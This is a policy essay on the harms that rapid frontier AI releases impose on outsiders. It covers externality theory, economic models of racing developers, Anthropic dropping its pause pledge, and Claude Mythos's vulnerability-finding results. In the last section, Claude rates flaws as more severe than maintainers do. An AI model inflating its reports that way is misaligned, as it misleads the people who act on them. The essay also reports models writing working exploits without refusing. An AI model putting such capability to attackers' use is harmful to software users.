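# Harms to third parties from rapid frontier AI releases, and whether regulation can correct them while keeping the market open

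## What an externality is and how it applies to a model release

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. The textbook example is factory smoke. Economists and policy writers now apply the idea to artificial intelligence, particularly the release of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build these models and compete to reach customers first. Critics say this race harms people who never bought anything, such as a person whose face appears in a fake video, a household whose electricity bill rises after a data centre opens nearby, or a hospital whose software has flaws that a new model can find. Some of the damage is hard to reverse, and in the critics' view developers release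 too much too soon. It is harder to say whether a government could correct this while keeping the market open to smaller and newer firms.

### What the price leaves out

The concept of an externality goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, though the word came later, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou described a person A who, while providing a paid service to a person B, also helps or harms others in such a way that nobody can collect payment for the help or enforce compensation for the harm. Factory smoke in large towns, for example, damaged buildings and vegetables, dirtied laundry and made people spend more on lamps, and the factories paid for none of it.

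Suppose a product is worth 10 to its buyer and costs the factory 6 to make. At any price between 6 and 10 both sides gain, so the sale goes through and leaves them 4 better off in total. But making the product also does 7 of damage to the neighbours, so society as a whole loses 3. Economists call this a market failure, meaning that firms and buyers each act sensibly but the total comes out worse than under some available alternative, which here is not making the product.

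If the damage were 3 instead of 7, the neighbours would still suffer, but the product would be worth 10 against a full cost of 9, and society would be poorer without it. So an externality alone doesn't show that an activity should stop, only that the price is a bad guide to whether it should.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the most widely backed statement of the problem for AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Their example is a system that lets someone make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, and the developer does not bear the cost. They treat this as an ordinary market failure, because the product costs society more than it costs the developer. They add that companies have even less reason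 to spend on safety when the harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. They write only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch, and by design they recommend no particular policy.

Not every loss to an outsider counts as an externality. When a better production method undercuts the owners of old machinery, they lose money, but their customers gain at least as much through lower prices. Pigou thought it was plainly a mistake to add the owners' loss to the social cost of the new method. By the same reasoning, a software company that loses customers to a cheaper AI model has not suffered an externality in the sense used here. Layoffs are more contested. Faivre and Cen cite recent work arguing that a firm that replaces its workers with AI ignores the spending that other firms then lose. Fraud and fake images clearly count, because the victim's loss doesn't lower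 prices for anyone.

### Four remedies, and Coase's objection

Governments have four standard ways of dealing with the smoke. A corrective tax charges the factory the amount of the harm. If the harm is 7 and the product costs 6 to make, it would have to sell for 13, so production stops. If the harm is only 3, the factory pays the tax and keeps producing. Both results are the right ones. A standard tells the factory how to operate. If a chimney filter costs 2 and stops all the smoke, a rule requiring filters raises the cost to 8, the product still sells and society gains 2. Liability lets the neighbours collect 7 in court afterwards, and a factory that expects to lose in court behaves much as it would under the tax. Permission in advance requires an official to examine the product and decide whether anyone may sell it, as happens with new medicines.

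All four need information that is scarce in the case of AI. Faivre and Cen say that a tax must be based on something measurable, and that if this is a poor proxy for the harm, some activity will be taxed too little and some too much. The firm may also pass the tax on to its customers, although such a tax is partly meant to work by raising prices. Liability requires a victim who can prove who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing law can handle this, since responsibility for one harm may be shared by the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user.

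Regulation is also harder when the developer and the government disagree about how dangerous a model is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator and counts only its own exposure to the harm, whereas society would count every household's. A tax on actual damage fails because the optimistic developer expects to owe little. The regulator could in principle adjust the tax to each developer's optimism, but a developer would then pay less by pretending to be worried. Permission in two steps does work in the paper's model. The regulator first caps the number of users and watches what happens, then either approves wide release or orders withdrawal.

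That is an argument for testing before approval, but it rests on the large assumption that the regulator is right about risk. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator overestimates the risk, the same scheme blocks good products as effectively as harmful ones. Their model also has only one developer, so it can't show how the scheme would affect a newcomer.

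Ronald Coase objected to the whole approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). He pointed out that stopping the smoke also harms the factory and its customers, so the question is which harm is greater. If the parties can bargain without cost, they will reach the less harmful outcome whichever side the law favours. In the example, if the law lets the factory smoke, the neighbours would pay up to 7 to stop production, while the factory and its buyer would lose only 4, so any payment between 4 and 7 leaves everyone better off. If the law instead gives the neighbours a right to clean air, the factory would have to offer them at least 7 for permission to smoke and has only 4 to offer, so the smoke stops in both cases.

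Bargaining is costly, though, because people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Coase accepted that direct regulation could well do better than private deals for smoke, which may affect a vast number of people in many different occupations. But he was not optimistic about regulation, because officials are fallible and open to political pressure, a general rule will apply to cases it doesn't fit, and sometimes the cheapest course is to put up with the harm.

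A model release is a hard case for bargaining. The deal in the example is worth 3 in total, which may be enough for ten neighbours to arrange a meeting but is far too little for a million. The future victims of a fraud can't organise, because they don't yet know they will be victims. A September 2026 opinion column in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, argued that people could see Pigou's smoke, identify the chimney and measure what came out of it, whereas the engineers who build frontier models cannot predict everything the models will do. The harms from a data centre's electricity and water use come closest to meeting Coase's conditions, because its location is known and its use is metered.

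### Forms of release and the value of waiting

Releasing a model means making it available to people outside its developer, and the method of release largely determines what the developer can stop later. The narrowest form gives access only to selected partners. Anthropic did this with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as a real example of the limited trial in their model. The usual commercial form is paid access. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, and customers reach it through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that the operator can then monitor use, limit its rate, identify users and block them. Customers' data is also exposed to the operator, which can change the model without notice.

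The widest form of release is open weights, where anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter them. Users get privacy and a version that doesn't change, but the developer can't see what they do with the model or recall the copies. A staged release starts with a small vetted group and expands to larger groups.

Ending access to a model does not undo the harm it has caused. A company can switch off a hosted video generator in an afternoon, but the videos already made with it stay in circulation. The form of release determines whether the harm can keep growing, but harm already done may be permanent however the model was released.

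Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so there is value in waiting to learn more about the harm it might do. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD credits the idea to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Suppose that publishing the weights would bring benefits of 10, and that the harm to outsiders is equally likely to be 2 or 14. The average harm is 8, so publishing today is worth 2 on average and passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If six months of testing would reveal which figure is right, the developer could wait and publish only if the harm is 2. That would bring a gain of 8 half of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4, which is double the expected gain from publishing today. Even if the delay reduces the benefits of publishing, waiting is still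 better as long as they fall by less than 4.

The calculation depends on learning something in those six months. Guerreiro and colleagues quote an interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". If harm shows up only when the public uses a model, keeping it in the laboratory yields little information and most of the case for waiting disappears. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite a 2024 model by Gans in which learning from public use justifies spreading a technology faster, provided that people can reverse the decision.

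Learning from use is valuable when the developer can act on what it learns. It can do so in a small trial or with hosted access, but mostly cannot once the weights are published. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, an irreversible release has no trial stage, so the regulator can only approve or reject it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for slowing down releases can be put like this:

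1. Some of the costs of releasing a frontier model fall on outsiders.
2. Some of those costs are permanent.
3. Faster release makes them larger.
4. No firm can slow down alone, because its rivals would take its customers.
5. A rule can do better than the unregulated market without shutting smaller and newer firms out.

It needs all five, and they are not equally secure.

The claim that costs fall on outsiders is the best supported. It holds for companies that use AI as well as those that build it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that risks a security breach by deploying a capable AI system. If a breach has probability p and would cost the firm L and outsiders a further eL, the expected damage to society is (1 + e)pL. The firm considers only pL, so it deploys at least as much as would be best for society, and may deploy more.

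The claim that speed adds to the harm is plausible but hard to show. If the same model would have enabled a fraud a year later, haste did not cause the fraud. Speed adds to the harm when somebody would have used the extra months to reduce it, such as a developer testing the model, maintainers of other software repairing their code, or a power company building lines. Bengio and colleagues report that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that the best systems improve from month to month while major laws take years. Both facts make it likely that haste leads to fewer precautions, but how much harm follows has to be shown case by case.

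Anthropic's reversal in February 2026 supports the claim that a firm won't bind itself in advance to stop while others go ahead. The company dropped its pledge to pause development or delay deployment when its safety measures lagged behind its models' abilities. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports the explanation of Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories carried on. The episode doesn't support the broader claim that no firm can slow down alone. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Mythos only to a restricted group, so a firm can evidently hold back one model for a while.

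The columnist in The National gives this as the reason AI companies now ask for regulation, since under common rules no company has to bear the cost of restraint alone. Large firms may also welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and Guerreiro and colleagues list this kind of regulatory capture among the risks.

That brings in the last premise, which I think most people on both sides would call the hardest.

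A compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a rule. Much of it does not shrink with the size of the firm, so a rule that a large firm can easily meet can keep a start-up out of the market. Such rules could reduce what is now a good deal of competition. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, with better models selling at lower prices, though it still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. Regulators also face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm.

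Some alternatives would burden firms less. Faivre and Cen argue that even small firms can often cope with a new tax, because they already file taxes. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) would rely on insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors, who all have money at stake in judging AI risk correctly. The paper doesn't claim that market forces alone would protect the public.

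### Benefits to outsiders

Pigou's argument also covers benefits to third parties. A lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll, and a lamp at a private door lights the street. His most important example was research and invention, where competitors soon copy an improvement and the inventor's reward passes to the public as lower prices. Model releases plausibly bring many such benefits. Rivals learn what is possible, and prices fall. A model that finds flaws in software can help the people who repair it as well as those who attack it. Outside researchers get a model to study, and schools, banks and courts get some practice with a weaker system before a stronger one arrives.

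If the product in the first example also gave outsiders a benefit of 5, the loss of 3 would become a gain of 2, and a tax of 7 that ignored this benefit would keep a worthwhile product off the market. Whether the total is a gain or a loss therefore has to be established case by case. The people who benefit are also often not the people who are harmed. For example, cheaper coding tools don't help a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video.

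The right response to a harm depends mostly on who bears it, whether anyone can undo it, whether rapid release makes it worse or a slower release would only have postponed it, and how the remedy would affect smaller and newer firms. If outsiders bear a severe and permanent harm that a few more months would have prevented, there is a case for intervening at release. If the problem is that the wrong people are paying for a power line, a better electricity tariff may solve it, and the release date hardly matters.

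## Why rival developers may release too early

A developer with no competitors has a reason to finish its model before selling it, because a better model earns more. If it has rivals, though, it may lose customers to them by waiting. Economists published several models of this effect in 2026, and in most of them competition can bring release forward. A tax on harm addresses the haste that comes from firms ignoring harm to outsiders but does much less about the haste that comes from rivalry, so it matters how much each contributes.

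### Two firms and a release date

Qi models two firms that start work on the same day and choose only when to release. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and harm to society falls as quality rises. The firm that releases first takes a larger share of the market, because its customers build on the product and find it hard to switch. Later income is discounted at a fixed rate.

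This worked example uses the model's simplest formulas. Quality after t units of time is 1 − e^(−t), which starts at 0 and approaches 1. Income from the whole market equals quality, and harm equals (1 − quality)². The discount rate is 0.1, and the first firm takes 60% of the market and the second 40%.

A firm without rivals that releases at time t earns e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) in today's money, which peaks at 0.715 when t = 2.40. If a rival has already released, the firm has nobody left to beat, so it still does best by releasing at 2.40, but it earns only 40% of 0.715, or 0.286. Releasing first at t = 1 would earn 0.343, so both firms want to be first at that date, and each would go a little earlier to beat the other. This stops at about t = 0.72, where going first also earns only 0.286. Any earlier, a firm would rather let its rival go first.

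Qi compares this with the choice of a planner, an imaginary official who weighs the benefits of release against the harm. If the planner gives harm a weight of 1, the best release date is 2.64.

| Case | First release (t) | Quality at release | Harm at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, 80/20 split | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Two firms, 60/40 split | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Two firms, 55/45 split | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
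| One firm, no rivals | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| Planner | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.005 |

With a 60/40 split, the first release comes 1.92 too early, and rivalry accounts for 1.68 of that. A firm that ignored the harm but had no competitor would release only 0.24 before the planner's date. Harm shrinks quickly as quality rises in this example, so even a planner who gave harm ten times the weight would wait only until about 3.29.

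In the paper, both firms release at the early date, but its payoffs imply that one should release early and the other should wait. If both release at 0.72, they split the market equally and earn about 0.24 each. A firm that let its rival release first and then released at 2.40 would earn about 0.29. The public would then get one unfinished model instead of two.

The firms also lose from the race. If a rule made both of them wait until 2.64, each would earn about 0.357, a quarter more than by racing. That gives them a selfish reason to want a common standard for quality at release, the remedy that works best in Qi's analysis. A tax equal to the harm helps less because it leaves the reward for being first in place. With a 70/30 split, Qi calculates that the tax delays the early release from 0.38 to 0.78 and recovers 54% of the lost welfare. A compulsory waiting period makes things worse if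 the developer has to stop improving the model while it waits.

I think a different limitation matters most, the assumption that a better model does less harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives false medical advice but doubtful for a video generator, since a better one makes more convincing fakes. For that kind of harm, extra months before release help only if the developer spends them on safeguards, a choice that Qi's analysis doesn't give firms.

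### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that the winning system causes a catastrophe. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

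The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda, quoted in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

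In an invented example, the winner of a race gains 100 if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Winning is then worth 60 − 120 = −60 on average. If two rivals are racing anyway, a third firm that stays out loses 120 on average. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, its expected loss falls to 100. Joining is better unless it raises the chance of catastrophe above 46%. All three firms would be better off if nobody raced, since they would then lose nothing.

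Several policies can help in this model, though only in some circumstances. If one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Fewer firms mean lower risk, and a government project that puts safety before speed can make private developers more cautious. Limiting computing power is less reliable. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, more resources may make the race safer because each firm can pursue both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

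In this model, a catastrophe destroys the firms' own prospects along with everyone else's, which gives them some reason to be careful. That reason is weaker for ordinary harms such as fraud, because a developer whose product helps a stranger commit fraud doesn't share the victim's loss.

Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the haste comes from the contest for customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories passing through a dangerous period, which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories take 18 months when they race and would take 69 under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, as in Gan's starting scenario, removing the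 contest first would eliminate over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If that chance is 25%, it would eliminate 69%. The contest's share is different if the laboratories are first made to count the danger they ignore, and averaging the two orders gives 65% and 44%.

This is weaker support than it seems for the worked example's finding that rivalry caused most of the haste. Gan does not measure how much customers reward speed. It assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them do so. Qi assumes a 70/30 split, and the worked example assumes a 60/40 split. In both models the size of the reward for being first is an input, and it largely determines the result.

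### The conflict with competition policy

These models suggest that more firms make the race worse, although competition authorities normally want more firms in a market. Qi calls this the concentration paradox. In the worked example, adding a third firm moves the first release from 0.72 to about 0.28 if the first to release keeps 60% and the other two share the rest. Gan finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows, provided the industry's total danger at a given level of effort stays the same. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, the others may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

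Few regulators seem to have considered how competition affects AI safety. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) list reports on the market for AI models by the British, French, Portuguese and Japanese authorities, and write that none examined this effect systematically.

The case for fewer firms is weaker than the paradox suggests, though. In Qi's formula, the release date depends only on the ratio of the first firm's share to each later firm's share. A third firm brings the release forward because it takes all its customers from the other latecomer. If it drew from both rivals, so that the shares were about 43%, 29% and 29%, the leader would still have 1.5 times the share of each other firm, and the first release would stay at 0.72. Qi's model also leaves out prices. Lower prices are the main benefit that competition authorities expect from a new firm, so the comparison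 is bound to favour concentration. A single firm would also still ignore the harm to outsiders.

Shrinking the advantage of being first could reduce the race without removing firms. Ordinary competition policy could help through rules that make it easier to move data and applications between providers. If such rules changed an 80/20 split to 55/45, the first release in the example would move from 0.20 to 1.05. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models, partly because these give customers an alternative to the leader. Qi is less sure about open-weight models, because a leader who expects a free substitute may hurry to earn what it can before the substitute arrives.

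Goldstein and Salib (2026) give much the same advice as the safety models, to leave a concentrated market alone, but for the opposite reason, because they want AI to keep improving quickly. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, they argue that a little market power can pay for innovation, and that price controls and similar rules could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. Firms that use their market power to fund faster development would not give anyone the extra time that Qi's planner wants.

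### How often developers release, and how long they test

Release counts partly fit the idea of a race. In the newsletter *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers. They released 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 24 in 2025, when the average gap between releases was 14 days. In the first half of 2026 they released 23 more, or about one every eight days.

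Part of the increase comes from firms that had barely started releasing models in 2023. The web post *Plotting AI model release cadence* counted each firm's major releases, excluding minor updates, and found that only two of five developers were speeding up. Its totals from early 2023 to mid-2026 range from 13 for Anthropic and 11 for OpenAI to 5 for DeepSeek. The change has also been uneven. According to Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, the average gap between models that took the lead on benchmarks fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days a year later, then rose to 28 days by July 2026.

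Frequent releases are also not necessarily premature. A firm that ships a small improvement every two months may take fewer risks than one that ships a large improvement every two years. Qi's theory is about how finished a model is at release, which a count of releases can't measure.

Qi also points to releases that come close together. The paper's most striking example is November 2025, when it says four frontier models were released "within six days", but the dates it gives run from 12 to 24 November. Clustering would be poor evidence for the model anyway, because the model's payoffs imply that one firm leads and the other waits, as the worked example showed. Better evidence comes from inside the companies. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 passed ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and moved resources from planned products to respond faster.

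Data on the length of safety testing would be more direct evidence, but most of what is available is anecdotal. Qi quotes industry sources who described models reaching the public "without a lot of holding time", with managers overruling employees who asked for delays. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories make it likely that competition has shortened some tests, but they don't establish how much shorter testing has become across the industry, or whether longer testing would have caught anything.

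### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The clearest case is Anthropic's change of policy on 24 February 2026. Since September 2023 the company had followed a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the first version set out capability levels and the safeguards each required, and promised a pause if those safeguards weren't ready in time. GovAI adds that frameworks of this kind have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

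Version 3.0 of Anthropic's AI safety policy removed the promise. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change.

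Anthropic kept the framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review and an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by developers worthless. He also thinks The Wall Street Journal's explanation, "competitive pressures", is oversimplified but not wrong.

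The episode fits the theory fairly well. In Qi's model, voluntary commitments delay release only if firms can't go back on them. Rivals ignore other commitments, which would include a policy that the company can rewrite. Gan similarly finds that when one laboratory slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would if the same rule applied to everyone. Still, the explanation comes from a company dropping a promise that might have cost it a great deal, and such a company has a strong motive to blame its competitors. The promise also concerned catastrophic risks, so it would not have delayed a model because people might use it for fraud or fake images.

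### Whether a developer would wait if its rivals did

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the gains, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. If so, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and an agreement would rely more on assuring each side that the other will not race than on forcing either to comply.

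At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms advance a technology, and each step adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. Both firms eventually stop if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but they may never stop if they find out too slowly.

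The same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, reach a similar result with a second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research gradually catches up. In this model, only racing is stable when risk is low, only restraint is stable when risk is high, and either can last in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival notices.

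High risk does not make firms more cautious in every model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms deploy as fast as they can even when they expect to lose by it, because a catastrophe would hurt them all whoever caused it, while only the winner gains control. The models' results differ largely because of how much the winner gets. If being first brings lasting dominance, a firm has little reason to trust a rival to hold back.

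Even the optimistic models give little reason to expect restraint over the harms that affect outsiders most directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would end their own profits. A fake video or a fraud would not end a developer's profits, so the firm counts it as a low risk, and when risk is low the firms race.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares developers who follow safety procedures with developers who skip them, move faster and risk losing everything. If skipping the procedures makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers tend to follow them without being told when the chance of losing everything is above about 78%. Below about 33%, developers as a group do better by skipping the procedures, and a rule against it would do harm. The model suggests that regulation helps only between those figures, where developers tend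 to skip the procedures even though they would be better off following them. However, welfare in the model includes only what developers themselves receive. Counting losses to other people would lower the 33% figure and widen the range in which a rule helps.

Rivalry can also make firms release too late. In the model by Choi and colleagues, each of two firms can release now, which reveals whether its product is safe, or test in private first and release later. If the tests are poor and the products are similar, each firm may wait for the other to find out what goes wrong. If the tests are good and the danger is moderate, the advantage of going first outweighs the benefit of waiting, and both release too soon. Choi and colleagues measure the delay against the firms' joint profit, though, so it is mainly a loss to the firms. When a failure would harm the public enough, and later periods count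 as much as the present one, the best outcome is for both to wait.

### Reputation and fast followers

A bad release can also damage the firm that made it, so firms have a reason to be careful even in a race. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* accepts this for many kinds of accident. A model that makes things up or leaks data is a worse product, so safety work is hard to separate from work on quality, and strong competition should lead firms to spend a good deal on preventing such failures. The paper's concern is rare catastrophes, where short-term pressure to win customers outweighs the firm's long-term interest.

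A developer's concern for its reputation protects its customers much more than it protects outsiders. A business that loses money because its chatbot gives wrong answers can cancel the contract. A woman who finds a fake video of herself online is not a customer, and the customer who made the video got what he wanted. Her complaint reaches the developer only through newspapers, courts or regulators.

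Going first may also be worth less than these models assume. Goldstein and Salib argue that training the best model in the world is very expensive, but training one that is just as good six months later is cheap. They also think user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by letting them practise on problems in virtual environments. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz 2026), an investor's blog post, puts the average time a frontier model stays on top at 41 days. By Tunguz's figures, the share of users a model still has by the fifth month ranges from under 10% to about 40%.

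Choi and colleagues see more lasting advantages. A product improves as its users correct it, an assistant that has learned a customer's habits is inconvenient to replace, and a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one. Both accounts may be partly true, with casual users switching easily and large companies staying with their provider.

However, even a small advantage can make firms release much earlier. If the split in the worked example were 51/49, the first release would still come at about 1.67 instead of 2.40. A firm without rivals would earn 96% as much by releasing at 1.67 as by waiting until 2.40, so a slight fear of losing customers is enough to make further development seem not worth the wait.

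When leads are short, developers also lose more from each week of delay. Qi's discount rate can roughly represent how quickly models go out of date. If it rises from 0.1 to 1, even a firm without rivals releases at 0.69. If a model usually stays at the top for 41 days, a developer that holds back a finished model for six more weeks of testing may lose its entire time there.

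## Claude Mythos and the exposure of flaws in critical software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic declined to sell its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, after finishing it, a decision that the theory of racing developers does not easily explain. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider crash it, read its data or take control of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

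Anthropic expected others to build similar models soon, perhaps with less care about who used them. Instead of releasing the model generally, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that make or maintain important software so they could fix flaws in that software first. The eleven launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

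### How exceptional the model was

Holding Claude Mythos Preview back protects people only if models already on sale can't do the same things. The best outside evidence on this is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders or security tools, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

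*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts in May. By then AISI had shortened its estimate of how long the best models' hacking abilities take to double, from eight months to 4.7. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

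Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security start-up, emphasises that comparison. In June he organised an open letter against a US government order that restricted two later Anthropic models. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, he said Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but not an "unbeatable cyber God". He said GPT-5.5 would also search a large program for flaws and write a working attack without refusing. Stamos thinks the real threshold came in 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 became better than people at finding bugs and far cheaper.

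Others tested whether cheap models could match Mythos's best-known finds. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small open-weight models the relevant code, and they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort's company sells a competing product, as does Semgrep. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a harder test, in which other models received a whole file and no hints. None found the right flaw. When the testers pointed them to the exact part of the file, they came closer but still didn't find it reliably. An attacker searching for unknown flaws gets no such hints, so Semgrep's test without them is closer to the real task.

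Results on working software also conflict. curl is a free data-transfer program used in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that a Mythos scan reported five "confirmed" flaws, of which the project's security team accepted only one, rated low severity. He called the excitement around the model "primarily marketing". By contrast, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 271 Firefox flaws found with the model and fixed in a single release, 180 of them high-severity.

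The difference is partly because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so the easy flaws were gone. A browser is also a much larger program than curl. Mozilla partly credits its own improved methods for running models, so Mythos alone doesn't explain the jump.

Most of these sceptics don't dispute that AI has made flaws easy to find, but they doubt that Mythos was far ahead of other models. Stenberg thinks all modern models are good at finding flaws. If he and Stamos are right, keeping Mythos off the market achieved less than Anthropic hoped, and the surge of newly found flaws had already begun.

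### Flaws found and flaws fixed

*Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The partners' figures are hard to check, because publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The record is fuller for open-source software, where Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported flaws to each project's maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the counts as they stood in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest ones.

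| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is only a possible flaw. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% as real. That rate may not hold for the rest, since Anthropic prioritizes the more serious findings. The 94% also includes real flaws that someone had already reported.

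The models also overstate how serious the flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude put 91.5% of flaws in the top two severity classes, while maintainers put 51.3% of the same flaws there. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's summary page listed 421 repairs when its detailed ledger showed 202. In May, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain.

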